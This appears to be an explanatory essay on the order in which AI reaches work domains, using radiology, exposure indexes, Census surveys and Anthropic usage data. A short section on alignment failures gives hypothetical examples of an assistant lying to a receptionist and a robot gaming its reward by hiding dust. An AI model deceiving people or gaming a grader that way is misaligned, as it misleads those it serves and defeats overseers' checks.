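# Which Domains AI Automates First: Data, Markets, Need and Risk

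## What does it mean for a domain to be automated first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has entered some kinds of work years before others. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to AI systems, while aides who help frail people wash, dress and eat at home still work mostly by hand. Software development and home care are domains, meaning fields of work with their own tasks, buyers and rules. The order in which AI reaches domains influences who benefits early and where faulty systems first affect many people.

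AI began automating software work early. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released Codex, an agent for programmers that opens files, runs commands and changes code as well as answering questions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and that people mostly asked it to carry out work, such as fixing a bug, rather than to give advice. All six authors held positions or contracts at OpenAI, which may have made them too enthusiastic, but the counts come directly from the company's logs.

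In home care, by contrast, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand to rise as the population ages. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports a projected gain of 847,300 jobs for home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035, and a projected loss of 752,100 in office and administrative support, partly because of AI and automation. The median aide earned $34,900 in May 2024, according to the Bureau. Some people already use robots to get around the house, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*. A growing workforce also doesn't prove that AI is absent, as radiology will show.

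AI is automating programming before home care, even though people need help with home care far more. One explanation is that automation comes first where recorded data are plentiful, work already runs through software and buyers have money, and that social need and the risk of harm matter less. Testing this explanation requires a careful definition of "first".

### From capability to delegation

"Automated first" can refer to at least four events: a model becomes able to do a task, a company offers a product that does it, people use the product in their work, or people hand the task over and stop doing it themselves. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) calls these capability, availability, observed use and delegation, and draws them as nested layers, each smaller than the one around it. Deployment means regular use in real work, as opposed to a test or demonstration. Automation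 means that AI completes a task without a person doing it, while assistance means that a person still does the task with AI's help. For example, a programmer who lets an agent write a bug fix and then reads every line has automated the writing but still does the checking.

In radiology, the reading of X-rays and other medical scans, these events are years apart. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and compared it with four practising radiologists at detecting pneumonia. The network beat the radiologists' average F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. The capability therefore existed by 2017 for one disease on one kind of image, at least on a test set.

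Many radiology products followed. Works in Progress' 2025 essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared over 700 radiology models. By early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices the FDA had cleared across all of medicine were for radiology. Use lagged behind supply. According to a 2024 estimate, 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all.

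Few of them have handed over the reading itself. Most of the cleared software is meant to assist, so a licensed physician must still read the scan and sign the chart, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. IDx-DR, one of the few exceptions, checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, but only in adults not already diagnosed with the disease and only when the pictures are good enough. In September 2026 a Berlin company, Vara, announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each of the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software. The certificate also only permits screening programmes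 to hand over this work, and they may choose not to. In the United States, software from the company Aidoc that drafts chest X-ray reports had by June 2026 received only a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

Almost nine years separate CheXNet from Vara's certificate. That lag is for the occupation rather than a single task, since detecting pneumonia on a chest X-ray and identifying a normal mammogram are different problems. Law and insurance don't fully explain it. Works in Progress notes that a model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital new to it, so some of the capability that early tests seemed to show was missing in ordinary clinics.

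The four events need not come in order. Use of an older generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms spread well ahead of its capability, helped by a payment from the public insurer Medicare. The FDA approved the software in 1998, and Medicare later paid radiologists an extra $7 per screening mammogram for using it. By 2010, about 74 percent of American mammograms went through such software. Yet when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that the seven clinics that had adopted it were doing 20 percent more biopsies and finding no more cancer.

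### Sectors, occupations, tasks and exposure scores

Researchers measure work at several levels. A sector, such as health care, contains many occupations, and an occupation, such as radiologist, consists of many tasks. Which domain counts as automated first depends on the level chosen. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images; teaching, supervising scans and talking to other doctors took up much of the rest. A machine that read every scan perfectly would automate one of the radiologist's tasks but would not eliminate the occupation.

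Most research on AI and work therefore starts from the tasks listed in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses 19,281 task statements from nearly 900 occupations, while Lee and colleagues used 18,797 from the 2025 release. Such counts change as the list is updated, and release 31.0 alone updated 208 occupations.

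From such a list researchers compute an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Dominski and colleagues show how one is built. A tax preparer's task of preparing a return covers gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the figures, reviewing the result, talking to the client and authorizing the submission, and AI may be good at some of these and poor at others. So they split every task into three to six subtasks and had three language models rate each one. The ratings yield three numbers per task, all from 0 to 100: *A*, the share of working time that AI could save; *B*, the share of the task that AI could finish to a professional standard with no person involved; and *C*, the share on which people keep an advantage, because it calls for physical presence, trust, legal authority or hard-won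 judgement. The task's score is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[A + B + (100 - C)]$$

and the occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. If AI could save 60 percent of the time on a task and finish 40 percent of it alone, and people kept the advantage on 30 percent, the score would be (60 + 40 + 70) / 3, or about 57.

A score of 57 does not mean that 57 percent of the workers will lose their jobs, or that any work has already been automated. *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), argues that exposure measures capture what is feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine how fast people adopt it. Dominski and colleagues partly address this. For time saved and for completion, they had the models answer once based on capability alone and once taking such constraints into account, then used the lower answer.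 This makes the score more realistic, but it mixes capability with some of the constraints on use. The three models also agreed much more on which tasks rank high than on how high the scores should be, and the ranking is what matters for a question about order.

Delegation is harder to observe. Lee and colleagues looked for it in about 888,000 "skill" files on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are short instructions people write so that an agent can repeat a job. They measured how closely the files' wording resembled O\*NET's tasks and used the results to rank occupations. This ranking correlated at 0.56 with a measure of what AI could learn to do and at only 0.26 with records of what people ask the chatbot Claude, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their explanation is that asking a chatbot takes little effort, whereas people write instructions for an agent only when they expect it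 to do the job reliably. This is plausible, but the people who write these files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, and a file whose wording resembles a task doesn't show that anyone has stopped doing that task.

### How models learn

Pretraining is one of the two main ways today's language models get their abilities. The model predicts each next word in an enormous body of recorded text from the words before it, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct words more probable. The model learns patterns in what people have recorded. Programmers have recorded a great deal of their work, including code, corrections to code and arguments about code, while an aide who lifts someone out of a bath leaves almost no record of the work.

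In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. The grader may be a person, another model or a plain program, such as a set of tests that software must pass. Developers often combine tasks and an automatic grader in a training environment, a simulated workplace where the model can practise millions of times. This works best where verifiability is high, meaning that answers can be checked quickly, cheaply and reliably. Nobody has a program that can tell whether a home visit went well, for example, but Johnston and colleagues describe the output of software work as "comparatively easy to verify".

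### Five candidate explanations

Data, meaning recorded examples of the work and its results, is the most obvious candidate for what determines which domains are automated first. If the supply of data mattered most, automation would closely track the amount of written and labelled data, even within a single hospital department. There would be good software for common scans and little for rare ones, regardless of patients' needs.

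Digitization, which is easily confused with data, is the degree to which a task's inputs, actions and results already pass through software. The internet has many videos of people cooking, but a kitchen has no software for a program to operate. An insurance office may do all its work on screen and still keep few useful records of the reasons for its decisions. If digitization determined the order of automation, AI would reach the insurance office before the kitchen, whereas the order might well be reversed if only data mattered.

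The market factor has two parts. The first is the wage bill, the number of workers times their average pay, which puts a rough ceiling on what replacing their labour is worth. Dominski and colleagues list 1.8 million American software developers at $52 an hour and 1.4 million maids and housekeeping cleaners at $12, so an hour of work by everyone in each group costs about $94 million and $17 million respectively. The second is market structure, which covers how many sellers and buyers there are, how large they are, and who controls the data and the customers. If markets were the main influence on the order of automation, well-paid work for large employers would be automated early, and work on rare diseases and languages with few speakers would be automated later, even where good data existed.

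Social need is the harm or deprivation that AI could relieve, whether or not the people affected can pay. It differs from demand where people are poor. If domains were automated in order of need, home care, and clinics in places without doctors, would come before tools for well-paid programmers.

If the order depended on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm from errors, domains where mistakes are minor and reversible would be automated before those where mistakes are grave. AI would draft emails long before it chose drug doses. But a dangerous use may still come early if the harm falls on someone other than the firm that sells or uses the system, which economists call an externality, unless a regulator or a court steps in.

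Comparing software with home care cannot separate these explanations, because most of the factors favour software. Programming has more data, more digitization and higher pay, and a bug is usually easier to undo than a fall. Only the need for help clearly favours home care. Domains where the factors are less closely aligned will provide more useful evidence. A factor may also affect one event in a domain's automation but not the others. In radiology, digital images and large labelled collections helped to produce models and products early, while liability helped to keep doctors from handing over the reading of images to them.

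### Alignment failures, and what "at scale" means

An alignment failure occurs when a system competently pursues something other than what its users, its developers or the people it affects intended. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for an early dental appointment. If the assistant gets tomorrow's slot by lying to the receptionist about an emergency, that is an alignment failure, whereas booking the wrong Tuesday would be a plain mistake.

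Many such failures start with a proxy, something measurable that a system is trained or told to pursue in place of what people want. Engineers at a video service want viewers to be glad they watched, but gladness is hard to record, so they train the recommendation system on minutes watched. Reward hacking means scoring well on the grader without doing the task as intended. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for every patch of floor with no visible dust can score by pushing the dust under the sofa.

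Most failures of this kind that researchers describe appear in tests and affect no one outside them. A failure happens at scale when it affects many users, when many copies of one system share it, or when one system repeats it over many decisions. A chatbot that flatters people may do each of them little harm but still matter because so many people use it. A thousand agents running on the same model are likely to have the same blind spot, which makes them poor checks on one another. Works in Progress reports that machines make 94 percent of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram. Scale is also part of why the FDA sets a higher bar for software that reads scans on its own. A hidden defect in the software could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed, while a careless radiologist endangers only one practice's patients.

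## In which domains has AI been deployed first so far?

Before 2022 the main commercial uses of AI were advertising, recommendation, fraud detection, speech recognition and translation. Banks began scoring card payments for fraud with neural networks in the early 1990s. By the 2010s search engines and social networks used models to predict which advertisement a person would click, and shops and video services used similar models to choose what to show next. Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016. Many of these systems acted alone from the start, because nobody can pick an advertisement in the fraction of a second before a page loads. Relatively few firms ran them, but they reached billions of people, so the number of businesses using AI is a poor measure of its early scale. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*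 that only 3.7 percent of US businesses reported using AI in September 2023, when the Census Bureau added questions about it to its main rolling business survey.

### US businesses by sector and size

The U.S. Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025), it divides them into six panels of roughly 200,000 and surveys each panel every twelve weeks for a year, so new results come out every two weeks. The survey covers only businesses with employees and, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), excludes crop and livestock farms, railroads and the Postal Service, among others.

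Answers from before and after November 2025 are not comparable because the Bureau changed its question. It had asked whether a business used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. On November 17 it widened the question to "any of its business functions". Tabarrok estimates that this raised the share of firms reporting AI use from about 10 percent to about 18 percent. In a chart that spans the change, most of the surge would therefore come from the new wording.

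The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The new wording made little visible difference to the results. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists 24.6 percent of businesses as using AI in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2 percent in the first with the new. The figure for the two weeks to November 1, 2026 was 25.0 percent.

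Sectors differ much more than that. In early May, 19.8 percent of all U.S. businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* ranks more sectors, using national Census data from the preceding winter. Information, professional services, education and finance are well ahead, manufacturing is in the lower half, and construction, transportation and agriculture trail. "Agriculture" here means businesses such as forestry, fishing and farm services, because the survey excludes farms themselves.

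Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. The pattern does not hold below 20 employees, where firms with one to four employees (23.3 percent) used it slightly more than those with five to nine. Use is even higher among very large firms in certain sectors. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found rates of 50 to 60 percent among such firms in information, professional services and finance.

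### Why other counts are so much higher

Payment records give a higher figure than the Census. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks which of its business customers pay AI companies. By September 2026 more than half did, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that 32 percent of businesses used AI, double the share a year earlier.

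Executives report the highest rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. For American firms alone the figure was about 78 percent, according to Britain's Office for National Statistics, while the Census Bureau found 18 percent in the same three months.

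Both numbers can be right because they come from different questions put to different groups of firms. The Bureau asks about the past two weeks and counts a café with three staff as heavily as a bank with thousands. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weighted firms by their number of employees, the 18 percent became 32 percent. The ONS notes that executives, by contrast, take a broad view of whether any part of their firm uses any AI technology, and that results also depend on the size of the businesses in the sample.

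Ramp's figure is about twice the Census figure, even though it misses free tools and AI features inside other software, which should make it too low. The most likely reason is that Ramp's customers are more interested in new software than the average business.

Much of the use is also light, so small differences in survey wording can move many firms from "no" to "yes". The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues personally used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Among British businesses with ten or more staff that use AI, the ONS found that just 10 percent use it extensively. Business surveys also miss some use because employees pick up tools on their own. In mid-2026, 55 percent of British workers told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35 percent of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it.

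The sources agree much more closely on which sectors lead. Information ranks first in the Census figures, in Ramp's records since 2023 and in both British surveys, with 61 percent in the government's survey and 58 percent in the ONS's. Finance is close behind in the American data. Construction is near the bottom wherever it appears, with 13 percent in the ONS figures, and hotels and restaurants rank even lower in Ramp's records. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives in information, communications and administrative support were among those expecting the largest productivity gains. The leading sectors are mostly ones the ONS describes as digitally intensive or knowledge-based, and many had already moved their work to the cloud.

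The middle of the ranking is less settled. Manufacturing is third in Ramp's records but in the lower half of the Census ranking. Real estate is second in the British government survey, at 45 percent, ahead of finance and business services at 39 percent each. The real estate figure is the government's own, but the other two come from an analysis by Dwelly, a lettings company that is building AI for property management. Among the five sectors in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), workers' use of generative AI was highest in finance and professional services but was growing fastest in manufacturing. A theory of what gets automated first should explain why software companies are ahead of builders, but ranking manufacturing above or below retail shouldn't count much in its favor.

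### From sectors to tasks

Sector figures don't show what firms use AI for. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that American firms using AI most often applied it in sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). In the British government survey, administration was the most common use, at 81 percent of firms that used AI or planned to. A building company that reports using AI is therefore more likely to use it for office work, such as writing quotes, than for construction itself. Two-thirds of American users said that AI assisted with tasks but did not take any over.

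The most detailed public record of the tasks AI is used for comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations and has Claude match each one to a task in the O\*NET list. Anthropic separates chats, where a person types to Claude, from requests that a business's own software sends through the API (application programming interface). API traffic is the better guide to automation because a program can send thousands of requests with nobody watching.

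Programming is the most common use in both chats and the API. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, found that computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34 percent of chats and 46 percent of API records in November 2025. People brought more than 3,000 different work tasks to chat, but the ten most common accounted for 24 percent of chats and 32 percent of API records. Fixing software errors was the most common task in both, at 6 percent of chats and a tenth of API records.

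By February 2026, ch use had become more varied, but API use had not. The ten most common tasks had fallen to 19 percent of chats but made up 33 percent of API traffic, according to Anthropic's report on that month (2026). Coding still accounted for 35 percent of chats. Programmers were also moving to Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code and sends its requests through the API. Claude Code inflates coding's share of API traffic because it breaks a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task.

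Anthropic also sorts conversations by how people share the work with Claude. It counts a conversation as automation when the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation, roughly what this field otherwise calls assistance, when the user refines the work with Claude, has Claude check it or tries to learn something. In November 2025, 45 percent of chats were automation and 52 percent augmentation. Automation had been slightly ahead three months earlier, so chat use has not moved steadily towards delegation. Anthropic's September 2025 report classed 77 percent of API use by businesses as automation, but that share had fallen sharply by February 2026. The definition is also loose, since a request to translate a document counts as automation even if the user then rewrites half the translation.

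How much people delegate depends heavily on the product they use. In Anthropic's mid-2026 report, a typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of conversation, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction. On a scale of 1 to 5, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code than in chat. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of work, and the rest came from a different mix of work. A ranking of what gets automated first would miss this effect if it considered only tasks.

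Beyond programming, AI use has spread most clearly to office work. Office and administrative tasks, such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling, rose three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13 percent of API records. Automated customer service, such as answering billing questions, was already common. Two more kinds of business use at least doubled their share in the three months to February 2026: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, and market work, such as monitoring prices and proposing investments. In chat, teaching and study grew from 9 to 15 percent of conversations between January and November 2025.

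Most of this growth was in tasks that some people had already tried. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier sample. The share of occupations in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed close to 49 percent.

These figures cover only one company's customers, who are unusual. In the survey for Anthropic's mid-2026 report, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, against 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent of the respondents whose usage Anthropic analysed were women. Anthropic is no longer a niche supplier, since by October 2026 more of Ramp's customers paid for its products than for those of any other provider in Ramp's index. But its products attract programmers, so its data will include a lot of programming. Anthropic's Index also doesn't cover recommendation systems, scan readers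 or other AI that doesn't run on Claude. And a task's share of Claude's traffic is not the share of that work done by AI, so if coding is 35 percent of chats, AI could still be writing a tenth of the world's code or nearly all of it.

### Health care, where the measures conflict

Two Census Bureau surveys seem to disagree about health care. In the business survey, health care and social assistance businesses are slightly more likely than average to use AI. Kent Applied's table shows that 20.5 percent of them used it in the survey period ending March 22, 2026, compared with 19.1 percent of all businesses. By November 1, the gap had narrowed to 25.3 percent against 25.0 percent.

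In the Bureau's household survey, which asks individuals, health care workers report using AI less than other workers. Between March 13 and 30, 2026, about a third of health care workers said they had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41 percent of workers in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). Adjusting for age, education, income and type of employment widened the gap to 12.2 percentage points. For administrative work, 17.4 percent of health care workers used AI, compared with 29.9 percent of others. Only about one in ten of the people approached responded, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

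The conflict mostly disappears once it is clear who is in each group. If a dental practice's receptionist uses a chatbot to write appointment reminders and its hygienists never use AI, the practice counts as a health care business that uses AI. The hygienists count as health care workers who don't, while the receptionist, who does office work, probably falls among the "other occupations". The comparison groups also differ. Small builders and restaurants lower the average for businesses, so a clinic can exceed it with only modest use, while health care workers are compared with programmers, accountants and marketing staff.

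The one exception in the household survey was the use of AI for "medical care", where health care workers were ahead by 11 points after adjustment. The questionnaire didn't define the term, so some respondents may have counted questions about their own health.

Ramp's payment records show lower AI adoption in health care than in manufacturing or retail. This may be partly because of how clinics get AI, since a tool built into a patient records system would not show up as a payment to an AI company.

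The sector average also hides differences inside health care. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, according to Kent Applied. The sector, which also includes child care, is too broad to have a single place in the order of adoption.

### The observed order

The table ranks domains first by how far they have moved from capability to delegation, then by how widely AI is used in them. No survey measures delegation across all of them, so the ranking is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could easily swap places. The top and bottom of the ranking are much more certain than the middle.

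| Domain | Stage reached by late 2026 | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Online advertising, recommendation and content moderation | Delegation at very large scale, mostly since before 2022 | Software makes most individual decisions |
| Card fraud screening, everyday speech recognition and translation | Delegation of routine cases, since before 2022 | People step in for disputed or important cases |
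| Software development | Very common use; delegation of many whole tasks, often with human review | Largest category in Anthropic's data; leading sector in every business survey |
| Customer service | Common use; delegation of routine enquiries | Automated billing and payment support in API traffic |
| Office administration, sales and marketing | Common use; delegation growing | Leading functions in the US and British surveys; rising share of API traffic |
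| Finance and professional services | Common use, mostly as assistance; some delegation in market monitoring | Among the leading US sectors |
| Teaching and study | Common use, mostly as assistance | 15 percent of chats with Claude in November 2025 |
| Radiology and doctors' offices | Many products and moderate use; delegation only in narrow exceptions | Doctors still read and sign most scans; outpatient care is ahead of nursing homes |
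| Factory and shop work | Limited use, with manufacturing growing | Surveys disagree on the rank of manufacturing; US retail at about 14 percent |
| Construction, transport, hotels and restaurants | Little use, probably more in the office than in the physical work | Near the bottom of the business rankings |
| Nursing homes and home care | Little use; capability still missing for much hands-on care | Nursing homes at about half the rate of doctors' offices; aides work mostly by hand |

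## How well have past forecasts predicted that order?

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, published the first ranking of a whole economy's occupations by how easily AI could do them. Other teams later produced rankings using other methods. Nearly all of these rankings are exposure scores, which forecast what AI could do rather than how much people would use it, so low AI use in a high-scoring occupation doesn't refute the score. But if a ranking put the wrong kinds of work at the top, it was probably based on a mistaken belief about AI.

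### Rankings from before chatbots

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by judgement. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They chose the occupations they felt surest about. To extend the labels to 702 occupations, they picked nine O\*NET ratings of job requirements they expected to be hard to automate. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces), two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four concern other people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).

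A statistical classifier then learned how the ratings went with the labels. It gives every occupation a number *f*, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those labelled 1, and converts it into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

An *f* of 0 means a probability of one half, and an *f* of 2 means about 88 percent. To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of their labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows only that the classifier could reproduce the researchers' opinions from nine ratings. Nobody could check in 2013 whether those opinions were right.

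Frey and Osborne's famous result was that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Most jobs in transport, logistics, office support and factories would be automated first. Automation would then plateau until engineers worked out how to automate creative and social work.

Frey and Osborne's forecast for office work has been reasonably accurate. But construction and transport, where they also expected a lot of automation, are near the bottom of today's business surveys, and software is at the top. Ten years after the forecast, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they noted that they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers and art directors as low risk, and asked whether they had underestimated what AI would soon do.

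The text of the 2013 paper contains a better forecast of programming than its index does. Frey and Osborne wrote that big databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification. They also argued that, outside the hard areas, computers could already take over almost any task if someone gathered enough data. But none of the nine ratings measures how much data an occupation leaves behind, so this insight did not affect the ranking.

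Other researchers objected to the method early on. Arntz and colleagues (2016) estimated risk from individual workers' tasks rather than whole occupations, which lowered the share of jobs at high risk to 9 percent across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Jobs also didn't disappear as quickly as forecast. In July 2022, Michael Handel, writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found little evidence of dramatic trends in the occupations considered most vulnerable to AI and robots.

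Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) rated individual work activities instead of whole jobs. Crowdsourced raters scored each activity on 23 questions about its suitability for machine learning, according to a review of these methods by the research organisation Epoch AI. One question was whether it mattered that people saw the result as coming from a human. An occupation's score is the average over its activities, weighted by importance. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the scores are about equally high in every broad group of occupations and differ mainly within groups, so the index provides almost no forecast of which domains come first.

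Webb (2019) used patents instead of raters. Webb found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and measured how much they overlapped with the pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. Because companies patent what they hope to use or sell, the scores contain some information about markets. They also depend on what companies were patenting at the time, before generative AI. By Epoch AI's grouping of occupations, Webb's scores are low for sales and office work and high for farming and mining, nearly the reverse of what business surveys now show. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped occupations differently and found office work fairly exposed on the same index, so it is less clear that the index failed.

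Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018, with later updates) started from the benchmarks researchers use to track AI's progress in areas such as image recognition and language. Online workers judged how closely each area relates to the human abilities listed in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities in which AI is progressing. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries led the ranking, and dancers and masons were near the bottom. This approach has held up best of the three, partly because they could update it by shifting the weight to new areas, as they did for language models in 2023.

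### After language models arrived

Eloundou and colleagues (2023) asked the narrower question of whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time each O\*NET task takes without lowering the quality. People with experience of such models and OpenAI's GPT-4 both rated the tasks, and their ratings mostly agreed. Survey researchers, interpreters and translators, and public relations specialists ranked highest. A decade earlier, Frey and Osborne had used public relations as an example of an occupation at lower risk from computers than dishwashing.

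Some of these forecasts described changes that had already happened. Ranking translators near the top in 2023 was correct but not difficult. Google had introduced its new translation system in 2016 and 2017, and a study by Yilmaz and colleagues that Epoch AI reviews found that the value of online translators' work then fell by about 30 percent in the affected language pairs, relative to other pairs.

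The table gives each index's leading occupations and its correlation with median pay, both from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

| Index | Basis of the score | Among the highest scores | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Expert labels, extended by a classifier | Telemarketers, data entry keyers, tax preparers | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Questionnaire on suitability for machine learning | Concierges, mechanical drafters, brokerage clerks | −0.07 |
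| Webb | Overlap with AI patents | Marine engineers, astronomers, physicists | 0.27 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Benchmarks matched to abilities | Genetic counselors, financial examiners, actuaries | 0.54 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could halve the time | Survey researchers, translators, public relations specialists | 0.42 |

The lists hardly overlap, and the full rankings hardly agree either. Epoch AI compared the indexes occupation by occupation. The closest pair of AI-specific indexes, by Felten's and Brynjolfsson's teams, had a correlation of just under 0.3, sharing only 8 percent of their variance. The other AI-specific pairs showed no correlation. (Epoch left out Eloundou's index because its data had not been released.) Animal scientists are among the least automatable occupations on Brynjolfsson's index and among the five most exposed on Eloundou's. Some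 economists suggest that each index may be capturing a different kind of AI. If so, no single index can represent AI as a whole in a forecast.

The correlation with pay also changed sign. On Frey and Osborne's index, badly paid work is automated first, while on the later ones well-paid work is. Scores rose for well-paid jobs because AI became good at language and analysis, and people who do that work tend to earn more. Most of these scores contain no information about pay or profit, so the change is not good evidence for the market explanation. It does make that explanation harder to test, because the well-paid work that would save the most money to automate is now often also the easiest for AI to do.

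### Tests against real use

Until recently, nobody could compare these scores with what workers do. Dominski and colleagues did so with a survey that asked a representative sample of American workers whether they used generative AI at work, in four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. In the 141 occupations with enough respondents, the share of users averaged 45 percent and ranged from 5 to 87 percent. The researchers compared these shares with their own exposure scores for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and agents.

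Exposure to the old machine learning had no predictive value, with a correlation of −0.01. The correlation was 0.40 for exposure to chatbots and 0.57 for exposure to reasoning models or agents. The change in exposure since the machine-learning stage was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 depending on the end point, and the change from chatbots to reasoning models alone had a correlation of 0.77. One reason may be that an occupation's level of exposure partly reflects lasting features of the work, such as how easily someone can write it down as rules, while the change isolates what the new models added.

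The survey asked only about generative AI, so it doesn't test whether the old machine learning scores predicted the spread of fraud detection or recommendation systems. Dominski and colleagues also built their score in 2026 with language models as raters, and those models' training data probably included plenty about who uses AI. Scores that existed before use was measured are a better test. Eloundou's index correlates with use at 0.73 and the 2023 version of Felten's at 0.70, so each accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations two to three years later. Both are good results, but both indexes came after ChatGPT's release, the hardest development to foresee.

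The other half of the variation includes some large prediction errors. Exposure rose by 65 points for computer programmers and 56 for web developers, yet 81 percent of the programmers reported using AI and only 43 percent of the web developers. Exposure rose least for cafeteria attendants and similar workers, by under 9 points, but 35 percent of them reported using AI. Some occupations had only about 20 respondents, so part of this variation is noise.

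Exposure also predicts use in Europe, though less directly. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Twelve percent of them used generative AI at work. Henseke ranked occupations by exposure, using a version of Eloundou's question, and found that use rose from 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth to nearly a quarter in the most exposed. Among people of the same age, sex and country, use was 10.1 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference fell to 4.9 points when Henseke also compared people with similar education, computer use, employers and industries.

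So roughly half of the link reflects who does exposed work and where. Exposed workers were more likely to use AI if they had a degree, did abstract work or had a say in how their workplace ran. Workplace size made no clear difference. The share of workers using AI ranged from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Exposure was more likely to lead to use in countries where more people worked at computers. A ranking of occupations can't capture these differences between workers and countries.

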